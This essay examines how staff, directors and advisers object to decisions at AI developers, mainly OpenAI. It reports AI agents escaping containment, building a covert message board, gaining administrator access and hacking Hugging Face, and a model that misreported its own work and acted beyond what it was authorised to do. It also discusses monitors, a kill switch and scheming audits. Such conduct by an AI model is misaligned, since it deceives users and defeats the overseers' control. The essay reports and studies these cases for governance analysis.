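# How safety advisers, board members and staff experts can dissent effectively inside AI developers

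## Who can object to an AI developer's decisions, and what counts as success

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train large AI models and sell access to them. Their own chief executives accept that the technology is risky. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Employees, board members and advisers sometimes believe that a developer is about to make a dangerous decision, and must work out how to object. Dissent means a stated objection to an organisation's decision from someone who has a role in or alongside that organisation. Private dissent stays inside the organisation, including its board. Public dissent goes to the press, the public or lawmakers, and the dissenter may stay in the role or leave.

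The disputed decisions concern training, internal use and release. The largest is whether to train a stronger model at all. In September 2026, some AI workers were pressing top executives for a pause until proper safeguards existed, according to The Irish Times. A developer also decides how to test and use a model internally, which carries its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The developer must also decide whether to release the model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

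Staff also object to product features. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over the prospect of advertising in ChatGPT (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*). Staff may object to a contract, such as one with an army or a police force, or to a change in safety policy. Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026 feared that the company would back away from a recent promise to give outside evaluators more access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

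### Advisers, directors and staff experts

An outside adviser typically sits on an advisory council, a group of experts a company appoints for advice it is free to reject. OpenAI announced one in October 2025. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company asks the members to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The members are researchers and clinicians, several of whom hold posts at institutions such as Georgia Tech and Boston Children's Hospital. They know a great deal about how technology affects young people's mental health, but they know mainly what the company brings to their meetings about its plans. Disagreeing with OpenAI need not affect their salaries, so they are freer to speak than its employees.

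A director is a voting member of a company's or nonprofit's board and has legal duties. Boards have binding authority, which means they can stop or change a decision, while advisers can only comment on it. According to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's controlling nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety across the company. However, a board seat does not always come with a vote. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC but is only an observer on the operating company's board.

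A director's safety in dissenting depends on who can appoint and remove directors. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints all the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At Anthropic, an independent trust holds special shares that let it elect and remove some directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust will control a majority of the seats, while the seven co-founders' 50.1% voting power applies to electing the rest.

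Staff experts are the employees who test models, investigate incidents and build safeguards. The week after OpenAI fired them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else." Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, during which Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. Wang had co-led the programme that wrote safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Outsiders would struggle to get this kind of knowledge, but having it doesn't give staff a veto. Even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal staff group that reviews model risks and safeguards, only makes recommendations to management.

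Management also decides who keeps a job. The three say OpenAI fired them on pretexts, to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. It says they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it agrees with the recommendations in their letter. A company has a real reason to discipline people who mishandle its secrets, and colleagues can't easily tell such a case from retaliation for raising a concern. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak.

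Staff also have less obvious reasons to hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of developers' safety promises, points to collective rewards as one reason. If everyone gains when a model ships or the company's value rises, an objector puts colleagues' money at risk as well as their own. The paper adds that employees may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements by talking to outside reviewers.

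Research on whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, gives a rough idea of the risks of objecting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers several industries, found that reporting harmed the person's career prospects in 43–57% of cases, and that four of the thirty received death threats. The cases came from public lists of notable disputes, so these figures can't be used to predict what will happen to an engineer who writes an unwelcome memo.

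| | What they know | What they can block | Who can remove them | What they risk by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside adviser | Their own field; company plans only as far as the company shares them | Nothing | The company | The seat and access to the company |
| Director | What management reports to the board, plus answers to their own questions | With enough votes, anything in the board's power | Whoever holds the appointing votes | The seat, and the vote that goes with it |
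| Staff expert | Test results, incidents, the daily behaviour of models | Usually nothing alone | Management | Job, pay, access to the work |

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the best-known theory of how people respond to an organisation going wrong in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who see the decline can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps some people arguing when they could leave. Hirschman was partly answering Milton Friedman, who liked school vouchers because parents could express their views by moving their children. Hirschman replied ironically that an untrained person might think "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

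Exit can strengthen voice or weaken it. A manager listens more closely to an objector who could plausibly leave and whose departure would do damage. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go, and the complaints stop. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, recounts Hirschman's image of a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through exit leaves less for voice. School officials might even welcome the drop in complaints when dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools. Anthropic is a possible example in the AI industry. Its founders left OpenAI, citing concerns about its governance, and their exit removed a group of critics from the company and gave it a competitor. No one knows whether they would have changed more by staying.

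Hirschman's theory has a well-known flaw, which Brian Barry pointed out in 1974. Members face two separate choices, whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can also speak out as they leave or stay and say nothing. Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could use to explain almost any result. The correction matters for AI developers because in several prominent resignations, people have spoken out as they left. Hitzig, for example, announced her resignation in a guest essay in The New York Times.

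In 2017, William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder built a formal model of when a threat to leave works. In it, a government takes something from a citizen, who can then leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives way only if it values the citizen's staying more than what it would give up by conceding, and if leaving would hurt the citizen less than losing what was taken. The researchers give the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market and could move its capital abroad. Governments kept taxes on that capital low without the family having to complain.

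If the model applies to companies, the three kinds of dissenter are in quite different positions. A researcher with rare skills, whom a rival would quickly hire, meets both conditions. An adviser loses almost nothing by leaving, but the company may not need the adviser much unless the council's reputation helps sell the product. A director who resigns in protest gives up a vote, and whoever appoints directors can fill the seat with someone more agreeable. So the director, who has the most formal power of the three, may have the least to gain from resigning.

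Schoppa thinks such models are incomplete because they start from groups that have already organised. The difficulty is getting people to organise at all, since each would rather let the others take the risk. People who cannot leave have the strongest reason to overcome this. A sudden shock can persuade them that others will act too, and existing social ties help to bring the whole group into action. He therefore expects leaders to respond when exit is easy and when it is impossible, but to be less responsive when it is possible but difficult.

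His argument concerns citizens and governments, and a company doesn't need its employees' votes. But it fits AI staff in one respect, because researchers who leave a laboratory still live in a world that contains its models. Events in September 2026 looked a lot like the shock he describes. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the matter in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote. Coxon's departure seems to have increased voice among the people who stayed, the reverse of Hirschman's drain, and a silent resignation probably wouldn't have done the same.

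### What counts as an effective objection

It makes sense to judge how effective dissent is by what the company does, because a dissenter can be widely admired without changing anything. The company may reverse the decision, delay it, or go ahead under conditions, such as a tighter age check or a smaller group of users. It may also change a rule that governs future decisions. If it does none of these, a recorded objection can still help a later board, court or regulator establish that the company had a warning.

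Real cases are hard to place on this scale. CNA wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would make it a reversal, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggests a delay. Rule changes can be the most valuable outcome because they can outlast the dispute that produced them, but only if the company keeps to them. Altman promised on September 12, 2026 to expand outside evaluators' access, and within a month the fired employees were urging OpenAI not to retreat from that promise.

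Whether an objection counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. OpenAI's well-being council unanimously warned the company about an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and OpenAI kept developing it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At that point the council had only put an objection on record. In March 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely.

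### Why influence is hard to prove

It is unclear how much the council contributed to that reversal, because The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, drawing on the Financial Times, gives several other reasons for it. Investors saw too little reward for the risk. Employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission. The age check mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases, and with 100 million underage users a week, that could mean some 12 million children if the rate held across all of them. OpenAI was also shifting its attention to productivity tools. Any one of these reasons might have been enough, or it might have taken several. The council may have helped by giving employees and investors arguments, or it may have been right without affecting the decision.

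The causes of the slowdown talk in September 2026 are just as hard to determine. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. The timing suggests that Coxon's departure had an effect, but the Hugging Face hack had alarmed researchers since July, and both executives had been warning about AI's dangers before Coxon quit. They also had reasons to resist a slowdown. Both companies were planning stock market flotations, feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and faced strong Chinese competitors. Coxon's resignation may have prompted statements that the two executives would have made soon anyway.

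OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported. That statement would be equally true if researchers had talked reluctant managers out of a release or if the model had failed a routine test and nobody had needed to argue. Executives may prefer the second explanation because it makes the company's review system look sound, while dissenters have an obvious interest in the first. Better evidence would be a document from the time that shows what managers intended before the objection and what changed their minds. A vote under binding authority can leave such a record, so a director's influence should be easier to prove than an adviser's.

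Many successes leave no public trace. If a manager drops a bad idea after a private conversation, there is no resignation, leak or news story. OpenAI says its advisers helped it decide which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. Few outsiders would have known this without the company's announcement. Defeats also go unseen when someone objects, loses and goes back to work. The known cases therefore include a disproportionate number of fights that turned ugly, so we can't use them to calculate how often private dissent succeeds.

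Finally, a dissenter can be wrong. The scale of outcomes measures influence, so an objection that stops a safe and useful product scores as highly as one that prevents a disaster. If a company ignores a warning about a small chance of something terrible, a year without incident doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Part of an objection can sometimes be checked in advance. The well-being council predicted that minors would get into adult mode, and the failures of the age check supported this. It also predicted that users would become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot, and OpenAI decided to wait for long-term research on that point.

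## How a staff objection travels through internal safety review

Staff objections often begin with something small, such as a worse test score or a log of odd model behavior. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds that a new model sometimes reports to users that it has finished work it never did. Whether the finding changes the launch depends on who hears about it next and what that person has the power to do.

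### From a test result to a launch decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments sealed off from the outside world. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. Before each new stage, the model has to pass a safety review, in which OpenAI considers whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

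During training, the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment, meaning how well the model does what people intend. Alignment matters more once people are using the model. A model that lies about its work might therefore pass the first review but fail the last, so it helps if the researcher says which protection the finding weakens and at what stage.

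The finding also belongs in the safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before it trains a model, while admitting that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all have to approve. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop isn't concentrated at one level of management. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job that used AI agents needed an approved safety case. A researcher who persuades one approver to withhold approval should therefore be able to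 keep a job from starting.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, is above this level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the April 2025 policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. OpenAI can't release a model with "High" dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it needs safeguards during development too. These levels measure what a model can do in areas such as biology and hacking, so a model could be dishonest without reaching either level. OpenAI wrote in November only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, so the researcher can't count on the finding reaching it.

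The researcher also has to work out which written policy to cite. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain complain that the Preparedness Framework predates OpenAI's restructuring and that OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical in hacking before the framework had any safeguards for that level. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

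A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and is meant to satisfy Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks this policy, and an objector can cite that risk. But the policy mostly covers released models, and it applies to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. The group calls it a watered-down version of the older policy.

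If something has already gone wrong, an employee can escalate it under OpenAI's incident response plan, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A response team then looks for the cause and contains the damage. It's less clear what a researcher can do after leadership has heard an objection and rejected it. The SSC can intervene, but it is a committee of part-time directors and is unlikely to hear routine appeals. NASA, by contrast, has a written procedure for taking a dissent up the hierarchy.

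Other developers divide the work differently, though METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features these policies share. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approved relevant training and release decisions. The officer also received reports that Anthropic was breaking the policy. Staff could make these reports anonymously, and a report about the officer could go to the board. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company could make a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability generally available only after an internal council had found its safety case adequate.

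Having a single officer makes it obvious whom to approach, but a lot depends on that officer's judgement. A report of noncompliance works when the company has broken its own rule, but does little for someone who thinks the rule is too weak.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best public example of an internal finding stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the model wrote better than its predecessors and was better at completing difficult tasks without human help. But in internal tests it was more deceptive than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, because it didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might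 be unsafe.

Researchers raised these concerns, and in late September OpenAI decided not to launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. The timing was awkward because the company's annual conference for software developers was the next day. OpenAI had launched models at earlier conferences, and it competes with Anthropic for developers' business.

It probably helped that the researchers could compare the model with one already on sale. People can disagree about how much deception is acceptable, but it's harder to defend selling customers a model that is less honest than the one they have. Even so, managers had a reasonable case for release. Jain said that staying within scope has to be balanced against avoiding "laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy. A model that keeps going when it hits an obstacle is more useful, but the same persistence can lead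 it to do things nobody authorised. OpenAI measured both laziness and staying within scope, so its managers could see how much of one they would give up for the other.

Jain also told CBS News that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for new models. Jain didn't put a number on the bar in these public explanations, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had fixed the bar before it saw the results. If a company sets a threshold early, staff who object can point to it when the launch date gets close. Otherwise they have to win an argument about the standard while colleagues are waiting to ship.

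The objection also had a senior sponsor in Jain, who ran safety systems and, unlike most researchers, could speak for the company. It is unclear whether Jain could have blocked the launch if Sam Altman had wanted to go ahead.

Recent incidents had made a bad release harder to defend. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and the Australian government and the United Nations had since found that the agents had got into their websites. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had said it was pausing training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of those models, but customers and politicians were unlikely to care.

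Finally, OpenAI gave up fairly little by making this decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, with further training, for later releases. Altman described the decision as normal and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. He has a point, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. Safety and commercial interests mostly favored the same decision, so we can learn little from this case about how OpenAI would treat an objection to a popular, profitable model.

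OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from earlier in the summer. A limited group of employees used a model that could work on problems for long periods, and they saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. By using the model, staff had shown that the tests were inadequate, which an objection based only on test scores could not have done.

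### The missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the same day it worked out that its own agents had probably hacked Hugging Face. Staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the agents began the activity that led to the attack. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
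|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The information did not lead to a wider response |
| June 27 | A security alarm led responders to a test of the models' hacking skills | On-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4–6 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about |
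| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 19–20 | A new alarm led to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face hack | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The trouble began in May, when nobody took what the team saw to someone with the authority to decide what to do about it. When responders dealt with the outage in July, the leaders in charge still didn't understand that agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone demanding a halt and being overruled.

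The June decision is harder to understand, because the responders had already found the message board and traced it to the test. People expect hacking alarms during a hacking test, so once the responders knew the source, they may have considered the problem solved. They were also checking whether the activity was an attack from outside, when the more important question was why the models were behaving this way. Whatever their reasoning, they assumed they should continue unless they had a special reason to stop.

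The same thing seems to have happened in July, when responders fixed the weaknesses they knew about and the tests restarted within days. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it didn't understand the broader implications for containment and alignment at the time. The repair had deleted the agents' message board only as a side effect, and by July 8 the agents had built another. It is sensible to require a fix before restarting a test, but here the fix left the models' behaviour unexplained.

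OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. So the company relied on people to notice and report the problem, without clear rules about when they had to report it.

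OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals should have triggered a response. Not For Private Gain argues that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The hindsight defence is reasonable for May, when the team may have seen only a small part of what was going on. It is weaker for June 27, and weaker still for the restart, because by then agents had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure.

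Outsiders have a limited view of these decisions. OpenAI commissioned a separate analysis from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, but asked them to look only at July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began on the day the tests resumed, so the analysis excluded the May sighting and the June advice. OpenAI's own report focuses on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing how staff had responded. Not For Private Gain doesn't know whether anyone told the SSC about the early warnings.

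### Who can stop a run now

After the incident, OpenAI promised to specify when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must act on it, and who can pause or restart a run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that for the most serious alerts, the responding teams must now pause the training run or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On June 27, staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to show that the alarm was false.

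In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Either a researcher or an automated monitor can give that order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If so, at least some staff now have a form of binding authority, though only over a single job. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often the system has been used or how many stops were false alarms. The rules on restarting may matter more, because a stop achieves little if a manager can reverse it the next day without answering the original concern.

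OpenAI has reasons not to give everyone the power to stop any work. False alarms waste expensive computing time, and the company says its security work after the hack caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. But its experience in September suggests that fast stops are workable. The new monitors took less than 15 minutes to flag the agent that had got past the internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

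That alert was automated, but many objections would never trigger one. A researcher may think that the monitors are unreliable. Fortune cites research suggesting that models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect their real goals, a problem OpenAI says it has tried to address in training. Someone who thinks the company shouldn't train the next model at all can't rely on an alert either, and still has to convince the people who approve the safety case.

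### Whether safety staff should sit with the model builders

OpenAI also changed who those people report to. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Jain took over as interim head. The safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relays a report by Wired. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

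Chen argued that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. In a memo that aidatumpoint quotes, he told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. He has a good case, because a safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except ask for a delay, while a researcher who works with the developers may get them to change the training.

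Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that a separate safety team can push back against colleagues whose work is to make models more capable. If aidatumpoint has the reporting lines right, a safety objection at OpenAI now passes through executives who are also responsible for research progress. Those executives may well take the objection seriously, but they have a reason to hope it is wrong. An embedded safety researcher may also find it awkward to hold up the work of close colleagues.

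The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell what a company has changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that the two sides agree different people are responsible for different risks, and that the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

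So a researcher with a worry about biological weapons should know whom to tell. It could be harder to know whom to tell about a worry that crosses these boundaries. The Hugging Face agents, for example, combined hacking skill with unauthorised cooperation, and security staff dealt with the hacking without understanding the cooperation. Constantin warned in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain should have it, though one executive with many other duties may have less time than a dedicated team to look for connections.

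Neither of the two big cases settles the argument. Staff missed the warnings in May and June, before the reorganisation became public in July, so it is unlikely to explain the failure. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the reorganisation, which shows that the new structure can stop a release, at least when the company loses little by stopping it. Part of the disagreement may come from treating where safety researchers work and whom they report to as a single choice. They can work beside the model builders every day and still report to a boss who isn't responsible for releasing the model. That would keep most of what Chen wants and give an objector someone to turn to outside the research chain of command.

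The departures of safety leaders don't by themselves show what they thought of the reorganisation. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported in August that Chloé Bakalar had left. Josh Achiam, who had led a team that OpenAI disbanded earlier in the year, reportedly left too. Tom's Guide cautions that people leave companies for many reasons, and that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence. Heidecke announced his departure days before the Hugging Face hack, so he can't have been leaving in protest at it.

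Departures can weaken internal review even when nobody leaves in protest. A new head of safety may not know about a concern that staff raised with the last one, or how seriously to take the person who raised it. Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, so when she left, employees lost the most obvious person to go to with an ethical objection.

### Outside assessors

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its safety work. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments to the US government under the White House Accord, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

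Depending on the assessment, the assessors can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks it falls short of Altman's September promise, which he understands to mean that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. OpenAI does have secrets to protect, and the access could still grow because these are pilot assessments.

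The outside assessors might also listen to staff, and they don't depend on OpenAI's management for promotion. Apollo is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months. The team will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a finding based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

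## Outside advisory councils: advice that the company may reject

Members of an advisory council usually have much less to rely on than the outside assessors, whose agreements set out what they can see and publish. OpenAI kept the final say for itself in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), six weeks before it named the members of its well-being council.

### How a council works

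The company picks the members. OpenAI was already consulting several experts informally when it set up the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and it then looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight original members, including Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only six members, and neither Johansen nor Przybylski was among them. Johansen is now OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to the company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). An adviser who takes a job like that can probably get more done than one who attends occasional meetings. But some advisers may be less willing to annoy the company if they know it might hire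 them.

The company also decides when to ask for advice and on what subjects. OpenAI promised its council regular check-ins and recurring meetings. It had already asked individual members about parental controls, but those questions were about how to build controls it had already decided to build. It didn't promise to ask the more awkward question of whether to build a product at all.

OpenAI's announcement also didn't give council members a right to see test results or internal documents. This can leave advisers arguing from general knowledge when the company has better evidence. For example, OpenAI's staff wrote documents about the risks of erotic chats, but it isn't publicly known whether the council saw them.

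In the announcement, OpenAI does not promise to hold votes, publish the council's advice or answer it in writing. By contrast, in 2025 it convened a commission on how its nonprofit should spend its philanthropic money, and published the report as the commission's "independent findings". But a report on philanthropy reveals little to competitors. Companies have better reasons to keep advice about unreleased products private, because a rival could learn from it and because managers are more likely to show advisers unfinished work if they don't expect to read about it in a newspaper.

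Some government advisory committees must follow published rules on these matters, but a company's council has whatever rules the company agrees to. An adviser who breaks confidentiality may not have the legal protection an employee would.

### The dispute over adult mode

People at OpenAI argued about erotica for years before the company had an advisory council. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that executives noticed in early 2021 that much of the traffic from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's models, was sexual. The game sometimes steered players into violent sexual scenes that they hadn't asked for. Late that year, safety staff wrote a ban on erotica into the company's content policies. At the time, their moderation tools could not separate mainstream erotica from illegal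 material. In 2024, some employees and executives suggested pornographic products. Others replied that OpenAI was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the ideas went no further.

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced its wellbeing council. Hours later, Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The post surprised his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. If Altman hadn't warned his staff, he probably hadn't consulted the council either.

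Fortune (2025) reports that Altman compared the plan to the rating system for films and said that letting people use AI in the ways they want was an important part of OpenAI's mission. He also suggested that explicit content would increase growth and revenue. Some employees worried that a ban on erotica rested on the same logic once used to ban LGBT topics. It isn't obvious why a chatbot shouldn't write erotica when adults can buy erotic novels, but the council was worried about what happens when the erotica can reply to the reader.

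The members expressed strong reservations, but OpenAI told them it was going ahead. At a meeting with company representatives in January 2026, they were unanimous and, according to the Journal, furious. They warned about dependence and underage access. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

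The Decoder writes that the council voted unanimously, but the Journal's article describes the members as unanimous without mentioning a formal vote. Their agreement is more striking if Przybylski was still a member, because he has a reputation for doubting that screen time does much harm to teenagers.

OpenAI had answers to these warnings. It planned to allow only text, which a spokeswoman described as smut rather than pornography. It trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need real-world relationships. It also planned to monitor the long-term effects, good and bad. These measures might have helped, but the council objected to launching the product, and monitoring can detect harm only after people have started using it.

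The dispute then became public in stages. In February, news reports mentioned that the council had asked OpenAI to reconsider. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, planned for the first quarter, and said that other work mattered to more users. It still intended to release the feature eventually. Later that month, the Journal published its account of the January meeting. On March 26, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the project on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. In September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

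### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January, the month of the council's angry meeting, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed adult mode inside the company, as the council had from outside. Thubron, drawing on the Journal's reporting in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, writes that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and, in a statement quoted by Futurism's Frank Landymore, that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

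The published reports don't contain enough evidence to decide who is right. Beiermeister lost her job during the dispute, which looks suspicious, but a company can't ignore a credible complaint of discrimination just because the accused person is a critic. As with the three safety employees it fired in the autumn, OpenAI cited her conduct and denied that her objections had anything to do with her dismissal.

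Whatever the reason for it, the dismissal may have made the council less likely to persuade the company. Advisers can't attend most of the meetings where managers make decisions, so they need someone senior to repeat their arguments there, and the head of product policy is an obvious candidate. None of the reports establishes that Beiermeister worked with the council. Even so, employees who shared the council's worries had seen a prominent opponent of adult mode leave, and might have decided to keep quiet.

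### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

In early March, about two months after the meeting, OpenAI still meant to release adult mode. That timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the company eventually listened to the council's warning. The private advice may have contributed to the delay, which the Journal's sources attributed partly to internal concerns and technical challenges, but it hadn't persuaded OpenAI to give up the plan.

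Publicity fits the timing of OpenAI's decision better. The company went from a delay to an indefinite hold in the same month that the Journal described the January meeting. The "suicide coach" remark was especially damaging because OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just listed these lawsuits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. Still, there is no direct evidence that the Journal article changed any executive's mind, and February's reports about the council had not led to an indefinite hold.

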